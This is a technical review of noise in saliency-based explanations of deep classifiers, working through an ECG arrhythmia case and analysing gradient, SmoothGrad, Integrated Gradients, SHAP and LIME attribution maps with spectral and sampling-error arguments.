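# Measuring noise in saliency-based explanations of deep classifiers

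## Attribution maps, ECG classifiers and the meanings of noise

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a heart recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. It often has millions of parameters, and nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading them. Saliency-based explanations try to show the reason by scoring each part of the input for how much it mattered to that decision. The scores often look grainy or scattered. Some of the scatter comes from the classifier and some from the technique that produced the scores, and researchers have proposed several ways of measuring how much.

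The full set of scores is an attribution map, and the procedure that produces it is an explanation method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution for a network $F$ that maps $n$ input values to a number between 0 and 1. The attribution for an input $x$, relative to a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Some methods don't need a baseline. Other authors call an attribution map a saliency map, a sensitivity map or a heatmap.

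### The ECG and a classifier for it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage that changes over time. Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves, which Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification*. The P wave lasts about 0.08 seconds and appears when the electrical impulse spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall spike that also lasts about 0.08 seconds, appears when the impulse reaches the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. The T wave lasts about 0.16 seconds and appears as the ventricles recover. The trace then stays flat until the next beat. Physicians diagnose from the shape, width and spacing of these waves. For example, a QRS complex longer than 0.12 seconds is one sign of left bundle branch block,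 a fault in the path that carries the impulse to the left ventricle.

The main worked case is Kelly and Blake's *Quantifying Explainable AI-introduced signal noise on ECG data with Spectral Entropy* (2026). They trained a 17-layer convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the trace, on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database. The database holds 48 half-hour recordings with 360 voltage samples per second. The network takes ten seconds of trace (3,600 samples) and returns one of 17 rhythm classes. Its design comes from an earlier group who wanted a classifier small enough for a wearable device and reported 93.5% accuracy. Kelly and Blake could not obtain that model, so they trained their own from the published instructions.

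When a wearable device raises an alarm, an expert has to check it, and a good attribution map would show the expert which part of the ECG trace to examine.

A map for this network is a row of 3,600 scores, one per voltage sample. At 360 samples per second, a normal QRS complex covers about 29 samples and a T wave about 58. If one abnormal beat decides the class, then 100 to 200 scores should be high and the other 3,400 or so should be near zero. But the classifier may well use much more of the trace than one beat.

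### What the explanation methods compute

The oldest method here is the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value and use its size to measure how steeply the output would change if that value moved a little. The method still appears in textbooks, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns students that the resulting maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), makes many copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps.

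Gradients can miss an input's contribution to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the gradient method attributes nothing to the input, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. In this example, it attributes the full output of 1 to the input. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), handles the flat region by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and propagating the differences to the input in a single backward pass.

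*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the outputs of a late convolutional layer, weights each channel by its average gradient, sums the channels and discards negative values. The resulting map is coarse, and software then stretches it to the length of the input.

SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Computing this exactly for 3,600 features is infeasible, so the variants estimate it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the classifier's outputs on inputs with some features removed, and Deep SHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT's backward sweep.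 GradientSHAP integrates gradients, much like Integrated Gradients.

LIME also relies on altered copies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch off random parts of the input, record the classifier's output for each copy, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The model's coefficients are used as the scores.

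*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, which masks parts of the input and searches for a small part that is enough by itself to keep the class unchanged. Under the scoring rule in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient alone scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5.

Two of these methods can disagree even without noise. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function that returns the smaller of two inputs, set the inputs to 1 and 3, and use zeros as the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because that input is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline and so alone determines the output. The Shapley rule gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values.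 Both attributions are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one is somewhat subjective. A difference between two maps therefore needs more investigation before anyone attributes it to noise.

### Power spectra and entropy

To measure how grainy a map is, researchers borrow two tools from signal processing and information theory.

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation comes from slow and fast oscillations. A sine wave has all its power at a single frequency. Adding a slow sine wave that completes one cycle per second to a fast one that completes forty and is half as tall produces a broad swell with a fine ripple on top. The power spectrum of the sum has two spikes, one at 1 cycle per second and one at 40. Power is proportional to the square of a wave's height, so the slow wave holds four fifths of the total and the fast wave one fifth.

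Kelly and Blake concede that using spectral analysis on an attribution map is unusual, since the map is not a recording. But the arithmetic works just as well, because the map is a series of numbers in time order. A map with one wide, smooth hump has most of its power at low frequencies, while a map whose scores jump up and down from one sample to the next has much of its power at high frequencies. White noise, meaning independent random values, has the same expected power at every frequency.

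Shannon entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over a set of possibilities, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin loaded to land heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. The same formula works for any set of shares that add up to 1, including shares of a signal's power. The two-wave signal above has 80% of its power at one frequency and 20% at the other, so its entropy is also 0.72 bits. If the waves had equal height, it would be 1 bit. Spectral entropy, the measure that Kelly and Blake propose, is the entropy of the shares of power at all the frequencies in a map.

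The power spectrum and entropy both describe a map's texture. If a ripple comes from the classifier in one map and from the explanation method in an otherwise identical map, both measures are the same for the two maps. Inferring the origin of noise from a spectral measure therefore requires a further assumption.

### Three things called noise

People who write about attribution maps use "noise" for at least three different things, often without saying which.

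One kind of noise is fine variation that the classifier really has. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified it correctly throughout, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot. A gradient map of such a network will look grainy even though every number in it is correct. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that these fluctuations are essentially meaningless, but they say that nobody can know beforehand whether the visual noise reflects how the network classifies or something more superficial. Even a correct derivative at one point can be a poor guide to what the decision rested on, as the toy function with the flat stretch shows.

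Another is self-noise, Kelly and Blake's term for what the explanation method itself adds to the map. They treat a map as a mixture of self-noise and model signal, the features that the classifier used. They argue that all methods of this kind depend on heuristics, such as random sampling, which inevitably leave a residue. The two sorts of noise can appear in one map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) splits the noise in a SmoothGrad map into a part that was already in the gradient and a part that SmoothGrad adds when its random copies of the input fall outside the range of valid inputs.

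Self-noise can also be deterministic. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can return different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every input. If the question is which inputs the output depends on, the answer is the same for both networks, so the difference between the maps must come from DeepLIFT's rules. If the maps are instead meant to describe the networks' internals, which do differ, one could argue that the difference is not noise.

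Noise can also mean clutter, highlights that a clinician finds irrelevant. According to Kelly and Blake, superfluous material in the maps is one of the main complaints from medical users. A map can be full of clutter and still be completely right about the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, explained a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on them. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

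This can happen even more easily with ECG classifiers. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) lists networks that infer a patient's age and sex, or a tendency to atrial fibrillation while the rhythm is still normal, all of which human experts find hard or impossible to see in an ECG. A faithful map for one of these networks could easily highlight stretches that mean nothing to a cardiologist. Chockler and colleagues accept this consequence because they hold that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even where a human would not find it intuitive.

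### A stray peak on a premature beat

A premature ventricular contraction is a heartbeat that starts too early, in the ventricles instead of the atria. Kelly and Blake took an ECG with one such beat, marked the stretch that contains it as the only part an expert would need, and compared the maps. The GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT maps both had their highest peaks inside the marked stretch, but they also had clearly separate peaks outside it, which Kelly and Blake call spurious.

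Suppose that one of these stray peaks sits over the ordinary beat just before the early one. The peak may come from the classifier. A beat is only premature in relation to its neighbours, so the network could well have learned to use the spacing, or its score could change sharply with small changes to those samples. The peak may also come from the explanation method. GradientSHAP uses random samples, and another draw might put the peak somewhere else. DeepLIFT makes no random draws once the user has fixed the reference, but the choice of reference can also distort the map. Against a flat line, every tall QRS complex counts as a large departure, and some of its attribution may come from that alone. A cardiologist who sees a highlight on a healthy beat and calls it noise is judging its usefulness, and that judgement can be fair whether the peak came from the classifier or the method.

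"Spurious" is therefore too strong a word, because the marked stretch shows what a human expert needs, and the network may rely on something else. Kelly and Blake state an assumption that would justify the word, that the network's evidence lies in just a few points of the trace, and they hold that this is true of their ECG data. They also say it is an open question whether a model's criteria should match an expert's.

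What to do about the peak depends on where it came from. If the classifier caused it, the weight on the ordinary beats shows a developer that the network may depend on context, and the developer can check how it behaves on patients whose ordinary beats look unusual. Smoothing the map to make it look cleaner could remove that evidence. Wagner and colleagues list side-information for clinicians and audits before deployment among the uses of explanations, and an auditor would want to see this kind of peak. If the explanation method caused it, the peak carries no information about the network. A developer would waste effort by retraining to remove it, and an expert would waste time inspecting the healthy beat. It would be more sensible to use more samples, a better reference or a different method.

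The cases are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between artefacts from altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method, so they argued from axioms instead.

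## How gradients amplify fine variation in the classifier

A gradient map can be grainy even when the classifier's output barely wiggles, because differentiation enlarges fast variation more than slow variation. The wave $\sin(kx)$ goes up and down $k$ times as often as $\sin(x)$ but reaches the same height. It therefore has to climb $k$ times as steeply, and its derivative is $k\cos(kx)$. Fourier analysis writes almost any function as a sum of such waves, each with its own height $a_k$ and starting point $\phi_k$:

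$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k \sin(kx + \phi_k), \qquad f'(x) = \sum_k k\,a_k \cos(kx + \phi_k)$$

Differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency $k$, and its power by $k^2$.

The graph of a toy classifier with one input and the output $f(x) = \sin(x) + 0.05\sin(40x)$ is a broad wave with a ripple one twentieth as high. The ripple accounts for about 0.25% of the power. In the derivative, $\cos(x) + 2\cos(40x)$, the ripple term has twice the amplitude of the main wave's term and accounts for about 80% of the power. The slope is 3 at $x = 0$ and about −1 at $x = 0.079$, half a ripple period later, although the output differs by less than 0.08 between the two points. A plain gradient map would therefore give the input a large positive score at the first point and a negative score at the second.

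### What averaging over noise removes

Suppose the noise $\varepsilon$ that SmoothGrad adds to its copies of the input is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the noise width. For a single wave, the average slope is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(k(x+\varepsilon))] = \cos(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(k\varepsilon)] - \sin(kx)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(k\varepsilon)]$$

The last term is zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. Write $C(k)$ for $\mathbb{E}[\cos(k\varepsilon)]$. Its derivative is $-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\sin(k\varepsilon)]$, which for Gaussian noise equals $-s^2k\,C(k)$, and since $C(0) = 1$ the solution is

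$$C(k) = e^{-s^2k^2/2}$$

Averaging leaves each wave where it was and multiplies its height by this factor.

With $s = 0.1$, the ripple's slope falls from 2 to about 0.0007, while the main wave keeps 99.5% of its slope. With $s = 0.02$, the ripple's slope is still about 1.45, more than the main wave's. The ripple repeats every 0.157 units, so noise of width 0.02 covers only a small part of one cycle, and the steep upward and downward stretches don't cancel.

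Those figures assume infinitely many copies, but in practice people use far fewer. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50, with a noise width between 5% and 20% of the input's range. For the toy function with $s = 0.1$, an average over 50 random copies would typically be off by about 0.2, roughly 300 times the error of 0.0007 given by the formula.

Wider noise also pushes some values outside the range of valid inputs, and *AdaptGrad* puts the proportion in SmoothGrad as high as 12.62%. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) shows that noise can also shift features of the map sideways in convolutional networks. Averaging maps whose peaks have shifted smears the peaks.

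### A band-pass filter over input values

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) extends this arithmetic to gradient methods in general. The gradient is a high-pass filter, which strengthens fast waves relative to slow ones. Random perturbation of the input is a low-pass filter, which weakens fast waves. Together they usually make a band-pass filter, which favours frequencies in between. For SmoothGrad, the combined factor is $k\,e^{-s^2k^2/2}$, which peaks at $k = 1/s$. At $s = 0.1$ the peak is at a frequency of 10, well below the ripple's frequency of 40. At $s = 0.02$ the peak is at 50, so the ripple is close to it.

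The noise width can therefore decide which input looks more important. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, both at zero, and the output $\sin(x_1) + 0.05\sin(40x_2)$. The plain gradient scores the inputs 1 and 2. For the same classifier, SmoothGrad with $s = 0.1$ scores them 0.995 and 0.0007. The order flips at a width of about 0.029.

These frequencies all describe how the class score varies with the value of an input, not how a signal varies over the time axis of an ECG or across the pixels of a photograph. For an ECG classifier, one input is the voltage at one instant, and $k$ describes how the class score oscillates as that voltage changes. A high $k$ does not refer to fast waves in the trace. Mehrpanah and colleagues make the same point about images, though they find in examples that fine spatial details are also more likely to be high-frequency for the model.

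Fine variation in a classifier can make its attribution map jagged over time, but a smooth map does not prove that the classifier is smooth in its inputs. Suppose an ECG classifier sums the toy ripple $0.05\sin(40x_i)$ over all its voltage samples. On a flat trace, every sample has the same slope, so the attribution map is a flat line. On a real trace, neighbouring voltages differ slightly. Two neighbours that differ by 0.079 units, about half the ripple's period, get slopes of opposite sign, so the map becomes jagged.

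### Squared gradients

A variant called SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, so that gradients with opposite signs can't cancel. At the top of a hump in the class score, for example, the slopes on either side average to zero, even though moving the input either way would lower the score.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also give the squared version a band-pass formula. In the notation above, it makes the score proportional to

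$$\int k^2\, S_f(k)\, e^{-2s^2k^2}\,dk$$

where $S_f$ is the power spectrum of the classifier's output as a function of the input. Their appendix assumes that the network responds linearly to a mixture of perturbed inputs. They admit that this is a strong assumption, and it is more plausible when the noise is narrow. Plain SmoothGrad doesn't need it, because averaging is a linear operation whatever the network does. For Gaussian noise, averaging is exactly a convolution with a smoothing kernel, a fact that *DAVE* (2026) also uses.

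The squared formula has a bigger problem than the linear response. The appendix equates the average of the squared slopes near the input with the total energy of a smoothed slope, but these generally differ. For the toy function with $s = 0.1$, the formula damps the ripple by a factor of $e^{-32}$, practically to zero. In the direct calculation, however, the ripple's slope $2\cos(40x)$ squares to $2 + 2\cos(80x)$, and averaging over noise removes the second term and leaves the 2. The main wave contributes at most 0.99, so in the two-input example, squared averaging ranks the ripple's input first at every noise width.

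So the band-pass account is exact for SmoothGrad but does not hold in general for SmoothGrad-Squared. This weakens the conclusion Mehrpanah and colleagues draw from the formula, that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory explanations when the user changes the noise width. The conclusion may still be true of real networks. Their saliency maps for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, do change a lot with the width, but the cause could be simpler. For example, slopes a little way from the image may be larger or smaller than slopes close to it.

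### Integrated Gradients and the sign of a score

With a single input, the average slope that Integrated Gradients computes over a path of length $L$ is the change in output divided by $L$. Over a path of length 1, the ripple in the toy function contributes at most 0.1 to this average, whereas its raw slope reached 2. Integration undoes the differentiation, so the ripple returns to its original small proportion. With thousands of inputs, the path is diagonal, and integration no longer undoes the differentiation as cleanly for each input separately.

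The sign of the result depends on how much of the path the average covers, as Mehrpanah and colleagues prove for a simplified one-pixel case. The main wave $\sin(x)$ alone shows this. At $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0, the output rises from 0 to 0.14 over the full path, so the average slope is positive. Over only the half of the path nearest the input, from 1.5 to 3, the output falls from 1.00 to 0.14, so the average slope is negative. They conclude that a negative score need not mean that the pixel counted against the class. This is a valid warning about colour-coded maps, but once the user has fixed the full path and the baseline, the sign in the one-input case shows whether the output is higher or lower than at the baseline.

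### Choosing the noise width

SmoothGrad's usual noise width is a rule of thumb, and users are tempted to adjust it until the map looks right. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the width whose frequency band best matches the classifier's power spectrum, measured by cosine similarity. In practice, a user computes squared-gradient maps at several widths, multiplies each map's total score by $s^{5/2}$ and takes the width with the largest product. The choice can apply to a whole dataset, one image or one pixel.

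The rule has the same problem as the squared formula. In the toy example, the average squared slope settles near 2.5 as the noise gets wider, so the product keeps growing and the rule never yields a width. The product has a maximum only if squared gradients shrink faster than $s^{-5/2}$, which may well happen when heavy noise obscures an image. The rule is still useful in practice because two users who follow it will get the same map.

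Their other proposal, SpectralLens, avoids choosing a single noise width by averaging squared-gradient maps over many widths, from zero up to a maximum. They set the maximum just below the point where the network's uncertainty stops growing normally as the noise increases. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the width at which each pixel's score is highest. In one example, the model relied on an animal's nose, and scores for the nose peaked at a greater noise width than scores for the rest of the head. They interpret this as a sign that the nose was the more stable feature.

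To test these choices, they removed pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest-scored pixel, and measured the area under the class-probability curve. This area is the deletion score, and lower is better. They compared the results with those of RISE, a method that masks random patches and doesn't use the gradient. The other network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

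| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients (no input multiplication) | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Integrated Gradients, squared | 0.168 | 0.186 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, width from the rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| RISE | 0.174 | 0.298 |

Squaring helps in most rows, by about 0.01. It helps much more on insertion, which adds pixels to an empty image, starting with the highest-scored. Higher insertion scores are better. On ViT-B/16, squaring raised insertion scores from 0.230 to 0.375 for SmoothGrad and from 0.227 to 0.401 for Integrated Gradients. The proposed noise width did well on ViT-B/16 but worse than the old rule of thumb on ResNet-50 (0.187 against 0.157).

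Much of the gain from squaring gradients may come simply from ignoring their sign, which weakens the comparison with plain gradients. For the plain methods, Mehrpanah and colleagues rank pixels by the gradient with its sign reversed, because their formula contains a minus sign. However, that sign cancels when the formula is worked out for a sine wave. Any signed ranking puts steep slopes of one sign at the bottom, whereas squaring moves them to the top. Averaging absolute slopes would also move them to the top, but the tables have no row for that method.

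### Shattered gradients

Ripples like the one in the toy function arise easily in deep networks. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. The slope of such a network is a sum over all paths from input to output through active units, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A small change in the input can switch some units on or off, which adds or removes every path through those units and makes the slope jump.

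In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the slope of a very simple network's output varies with its input. The network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, with random, untrained weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slopes formed a wandering curve in which neighbouring values were similar, but with 24 layers they looked like white noise.

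The theorem gives the correlation between the slopes at two typical inputs as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Two inputs are typical if, in each layer, half of the units are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Only half of the units active for one input are then active for the other, so each extra layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. For 24 layers, the correlation is about 1 in 17 million.

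Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, which gives the signal a direct route past the layer. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling between layers, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the network also multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 even at 100 layers.

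The theory covers only networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, so the $1/2^L$ figure should not be applied to Kelly and Blake's trained 17-layer ECG classifier. But an untrained network has learned nothing about its task, and its gradients are still grainy, so part of the grain in a gradient map can be exactly correct yet unrelated to what the classifier learned. Training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute noisy gradient maps to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels.

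### Checkerboards from pooling and strided convolution

Another kind of fine variation runs across the map, over pixels or over time. It comes from the layers that shrink the data in a convolutional network, such as a convolution with stride 2, which moves its filter two steps at a time. Shu (2026) explains in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* that the backward pass spreads the gradient out again by inserting zeros and then applying the filter, which leaves a periodic pattern if the filter is uneven.

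In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16×16 image at stride 2 and add up the outputs. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the rest get +1, in a regular grid. The equivalent on an ECG is a two-sample filter with the weights 1 and −1, which gives a map that alternates between +1 and −1 from sample to sample. At 360 samples per second, the map oscillates at 180 cycles per second, the highest frequency it can represent. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain layers with an extreme case of such a filter, one that is a single pixel wide with stride 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the input positions of such a layer receive any gradient through it.

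Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to one position and nothing to its neighbours. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the spatial spectrum of the gradient layer by layer in a ResNet-50. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step, in both the trained network and an untrained copy. The jumps shrank when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly across the window. In VGG16, an older image classifier, pooling with stride 1 added less high-frequency power than pooling with stride 2.

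Their remedy, FORGrad, removes high spatial frequencies from the gradient before the explanation method uses it. On 1,280 ImageNet photographs, faithfulness, measured as insertion minus deletion, rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. RISE scored 0.41 but took over ten times as long as SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's large gain suggests that averaging over noisy inputs leaves a lot of fine spatial variation in the gradient.

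Two methods that already discard the sign did not improve. SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients, stayed at 0.36, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, went from 0.36 to 0.35. This may be because squaring a map that alternates between +1 and −1 turns it into a flat line, as in the small ECG example.

Muzellec and colleagues choose the cut-off frequency for each network and method by maximising the same faithfulness score they report. This is legitimate because they use separate photographs for the two steps, but it does favour the filter on that score. Filtering hardly changed a second measure, which correlates a map's pixel scores with the effect of blanking random sets of pixels. They attribute this to the measure's bias towards grainy maps, and random grainy maps did score higher on it than random smooth ones (0.31 against 0.14). On the faithfulness score,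 random smooth maps had no advantage over random grainy ones, which is some reassurance that FORGrad's improvement doesn't come only from blurring the maps.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the pooling explanation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats it and includes FORGrad among the methods it compares. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) objects that FORGrad's filter uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies, even where an image's fine detail matters. FORGrad also helps less on vision transformers, which have no max-pooling.

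Experiments by Herdt and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard carries some information about the classifier, and so may not be just an artefact. They worked with maps of hidden layers, where the pattern is strong. In one test they left the network unchanged and removed the checkerboard by averaging four slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each strided layer. With DeepLIFT on ImageNet networks, insertion improved by 0.84%, but deletion got 16.2% worse. In another test they replaced the strided layers with smoother ones trained to imitate the originals. The new ResNet-50 was almost as accurate (76.05% against 76.15%), and its maps had less noise. Insertion improved by 2.14%, but deletion got 11.8% worse.

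Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some pixels more than others because its strided layers treat them unequally. If so, the checkerboard partly reflects how the classifier works, even though it looks useless. They also tested a network that detects tumours in tissue images. With Integrated Gradients, the original version of this network, which leaves the checkerboard in, had the best insertion and deletion scores.

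## Noise from sampling, surrogate models and upsampling

Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and LIME run the classifier on altered copies of the input and estimate each score from how the output changes. Because they do not differentiate the classifier, they avoid the checkerboard patterns that come from the backward pass. However, they introduce sampling error, because a map can have thousands of scores and software often makes only a few dozen copies. Other errors, such as those from upsampling a coarse map or choosing a baseline, are the same on every run.

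### Shapley values from random orderings

A Shapley value depends on what the classifier returns when it has only some of the features. Write $v(S)$ for the class score when the features in the set $S$ keep their real values and a baseline value, such as zero, replaces the rest. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

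The bracket on the right is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in the score when $i$ joins the set. The weights make the sum equal to the average marginal contribution over all orderings of the features. For a 3,600-sample ECG, the number of possible sets has 1,084 digits. *Shapley Value Sampling*, a documentation page for the open-source explanation library Captum, advises exact calculation only for inputs with fewer than about seven features.

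The sampling estimator starts from the baseline and restores the real values one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one changes the output. It repeats this with new orderings and averages each value's changes. Captum uses 25 orderings by default, which requires about 90,000 runs of the classifier for this ECG.

Each score is then an average of $m$ random contributions, one per ordering. If the contributions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the score is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, for example, 25 orderings give a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are also independent and normal, the largest of 3,600 random scores is typically about 3.6 standard errors, or 0.07. A voltage sample with a true score of 0.05 is then hard to distinguish from noise, since about 22 irrelevant samples will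 score above 0.05 by chance. With 400 orderings, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the largest random score to about 0.018, so the true score stands out, but the number of runs rises to 1.44 million.

The errors may be far from normal, though. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least 1,800 of the 3,600 samples have their real values and 0 otherwise. Every sample matters equally, so each has a true Shapley value of 1/3,600, and the correct map is flat. But in any one ordering, whichever sample comes 1,800th gets all the credit. After 25 orderings, the map has about 25 isolated spikes of height 0.04 and zeros everywhere else. These spikes are entirely sampling error and would appear elsewhere in another run, even though the map looks like a precise explanation.

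### KernelSHAP and LIME as regressions

KernelSHAP replaces the orderings with a regression. It describes each altered copy by a list $z$ of ones and zeros, one for each feature, where 1 means that the feature keeps its real value. It then looks for scores $\beta$ that predict the classifier's output on the copies as closely as possible:

$$\min_\beta \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(v(\mathbf{0}) + z_j^T\beta - v(z_j)\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \beta_i = v(\mathbf{1}) - v(\mathbf{0})$$

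Here $v(\mathbf{0})$ is the output with every feature at the baseline and $v(\mathbf{1})$ is the output for the original input. If the number of features left on varies across the copies according to the right distribution, the scores approach the Shapley values as $n$ grows. LIME fits a similar regression, but it usually switches each feature on or off with equal probability.

With fewer copies than features, the regression has no unique solution. Suppose the only copy has two features switched on, and together they raise the output by 0.6. Scores of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.4 all fit perfectly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives the general solution, in which the scores depend on the inverse of a $d \times d$ matrix that averages the products $z_jz_j^T$. For the ECG, this matrix has 3,600 rows and columns, and it has no inverse unless there are at least 3,600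 copies.

Captum's source code sets KernelSHAP's default to 25 copies, although the accompanying description gives 50. The first copy is the original input and the second is entirely baseline, which leaves 23 random ones. About half of these will keep less than 1% of the trace or remove less than 1% of it, because the Shapley weights favour very small and very large sets of features. Unless the user groups the voltage samples, each one counts as a separate feature, and the regression has to estimate 3,600 scores from 25 outputs.

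The software still produces a map, because a standard least-squares routine returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared scores. In that solution, each score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ones and zeros that the sample received in the 23 random copies, and the classifier affects only the weights. Neighbouring samples received their ones and zeros independently, so their scores differ at random and the map looks like white noise.

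Kelly and Blake ran Captum's KernelSHAP on their ECGs with default settings, got maps close to white noise, and concluded that KernelSHAP is a poor choice for explaining ECG classifiers. But the default number of samples would produce similarly noisy maps for almost any classifier with 3,600 inputs. Their experiment shows that this default is unsuitable but doesn't establish whether KernelSHAP would work with more samples.

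Captum's version of LIME has the same problem, but the effect on the scores is different. According to Captum's source code, it also makes 25 copies, and it fits them with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the scores. The lasso can keep at most as many non-zero scores as there are copies, so at least 3,575 of the 3,600 scores are exactly zero. With only 25 copies, the on/off pattern of an irrelevant voltage sample can correlate with the classifier's output by chance, and the largest of 3,600 such correlations is typically about 0.7. A voltage sample that matters would therefore have to account for about half of the variation in the output to stand out. Captum only warns users above 10,000 features, so they get no warning here.

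### How many samples are enough

Making slightly more copies than there are features gives the regression a unique answer, but a poor one. For LIME without the penalty, the standard error of each score is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n - 3601}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the typical gap between the classifier's output and the best linear fit. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, 3,701 copies give a standard error of 0.02, and 10,000 copies give 0.0025.

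Covert and Lee measured KernelSHAP's error by explaining one prediction from a census income model 250 times and comparing the results with the true values. Almost all of the error was variance, meaning scatter from run to run, rather than bias. They proved that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP falls as $1/n$, and found the same rate experimentally for the original.

They also found that they could reduce the variance with little extra computation by pairing each random copy with its complement, which switches on the features that were off. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many copies as the paired version for the same accuracy, and about 9 times as many on average. The largest of these problems had 100 features, so the gain for 3,600 features could be quite different.

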